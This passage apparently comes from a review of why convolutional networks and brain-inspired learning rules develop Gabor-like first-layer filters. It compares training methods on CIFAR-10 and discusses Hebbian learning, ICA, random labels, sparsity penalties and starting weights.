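*Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) reports a test that goes against the claim that different training methods reach similar filters. It compares first-layer filters from a convolutional network trained in four ways on CIFAR-10 photographs. Each filter's score is the highest value in its spectrum divided by the average value.

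| Training | Score (± standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| Backpropagation (ordinary training) | 1.99 ± 0.52 |
| Feedback alignment | 1.82 ± 0.36 |
| Spike-timing-dependent plasticity | 1.79 ± 0.47 |
| Predictive coding | 1.73 ± 0.45 |
| None (random weights) | 1.73 ± 0.45 |

None of the four produced filters that were clearly more Gabor-like than random weights. The score for this is crude, because a plain blob also has a single strong peak in its spectrum, but the filters did look like patches of opposing colours rather than stripes. All four used convolution and photographs, so neither can be sufficient to produce Gabor-like filters. Bertoni and colleagues did get such filters from greyscale versions of these photographs, so colour may have made the difference, as it did for Caron and colleagues.

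Shuffling the pixels in the same way for every image would better separate the effect of architecture from that of the data. A fully connected network would learn the same filters as before, but with their pixels shuffled, because its architecture does not encode which pixels are neighbours. In a convolutional network, each kernel would cover pixels from unrelated parts of the scene. If convolution alone leads to oriented band-pass filters, they should still appear.

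### Objectives, penalties and starting weights

The similarity between sparse coding, ICA and models of learning in the brain has a more specific explanation. Brito and Gerstner (2016), in *Nonlinear Hebbian Learning as a Unifying Principle in Receptive Field Formation*, show that for a single unit they all change the weights by a rule of the form

Δw ∝ x · f(w·x),

where x is the input and only the function f differs between methods. The rule climbs towards weights that maximise the average of F(w·x), where F is the integral of f. If f is a straight line, F measures variance, which is the same for every filter once the images have been whitened. A curved f responds to structure beyond pairs.

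Brito and Gerstner calculated this average on whitened photographs for five choices of f. In all five cases, the average was higher for a small oriented edge than for a random pattern or an edge that filled the patch. They then trained units with ten functions and with the negative of each. Seven of the ten produced small oriented filters, and the negatives of those seven produced random patterns. Many curved functions can therefore produce small oriented filters, provided they have the right sign.

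Image preparation and the number of units affected the filters more than the choice of f did. When whitening was imperfect, small networks learned wide filters that resembled principal components, while a network of 1,000 competing units also learned smaller ones. Brito and Gerstner conclude that oriented filters alone are not enough to tell which of these theories describes the visual cortex.

This result doesn't apply directly to a classifier, where each change to a filter also depends on the error from later layers, and therefore on the task.

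The agreement between training methods doesn't mean that these filters code images much better than others, because a training rule can reliably lead to one shape even when the benefit is small. *Natural Image Coding in V1* compares ICA filters with principal components and with random filters whose outputs are also uncorrelated. The ICA filters' distinctive shape gave no clear advantage in removing redundancy or in coding efficiency.

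Training with random labels tests how much the task matters, because it leaves the images unchanged but removes any connection between an image and its label. Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues prove in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) that the principal components of a network's weights still align with those of the data. Networks trained this way then learned real tasks faster than networks that started from scratch. The alignment agrees with Guth and Ménard's finding that the leading patterns in kernels stayed similar under random labels. But both results concern covariance, so they don't show that random labels also lead to localised, oriented filters.

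Penalties can determine whether small, localised filters appear. *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch* (2020) trained the same fully connected network on photographs with and without β-LASSO, a method that pushes unneeded weights to zero. Ordinary gradient descent didn't produce localised filters, but β-LASSO did. On three image collections, the β-LASSO network's accuracy was at most 2.5 points below that of a network with local connections built in. The penalty doesn't favour neighbouring pixels, so the locality must have come from the photographs. The failure of ordinary training also shows that convolution helps in practice by supplying local connections that a fully connected network has trouble finding.

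Starting weights had little influence on whether Lufkin and colleagues' units became localised, but they did influence where the units localised. The images had the same statistics at every position, so the data favoured no position over another. Their equation predicted the exact position of the bump from the starting weights and the data's statistics in 26 of 28 runs. Starting weights can matter far more in other networks, such as the audio front ends whose filters stayed close to their initial frequencies.
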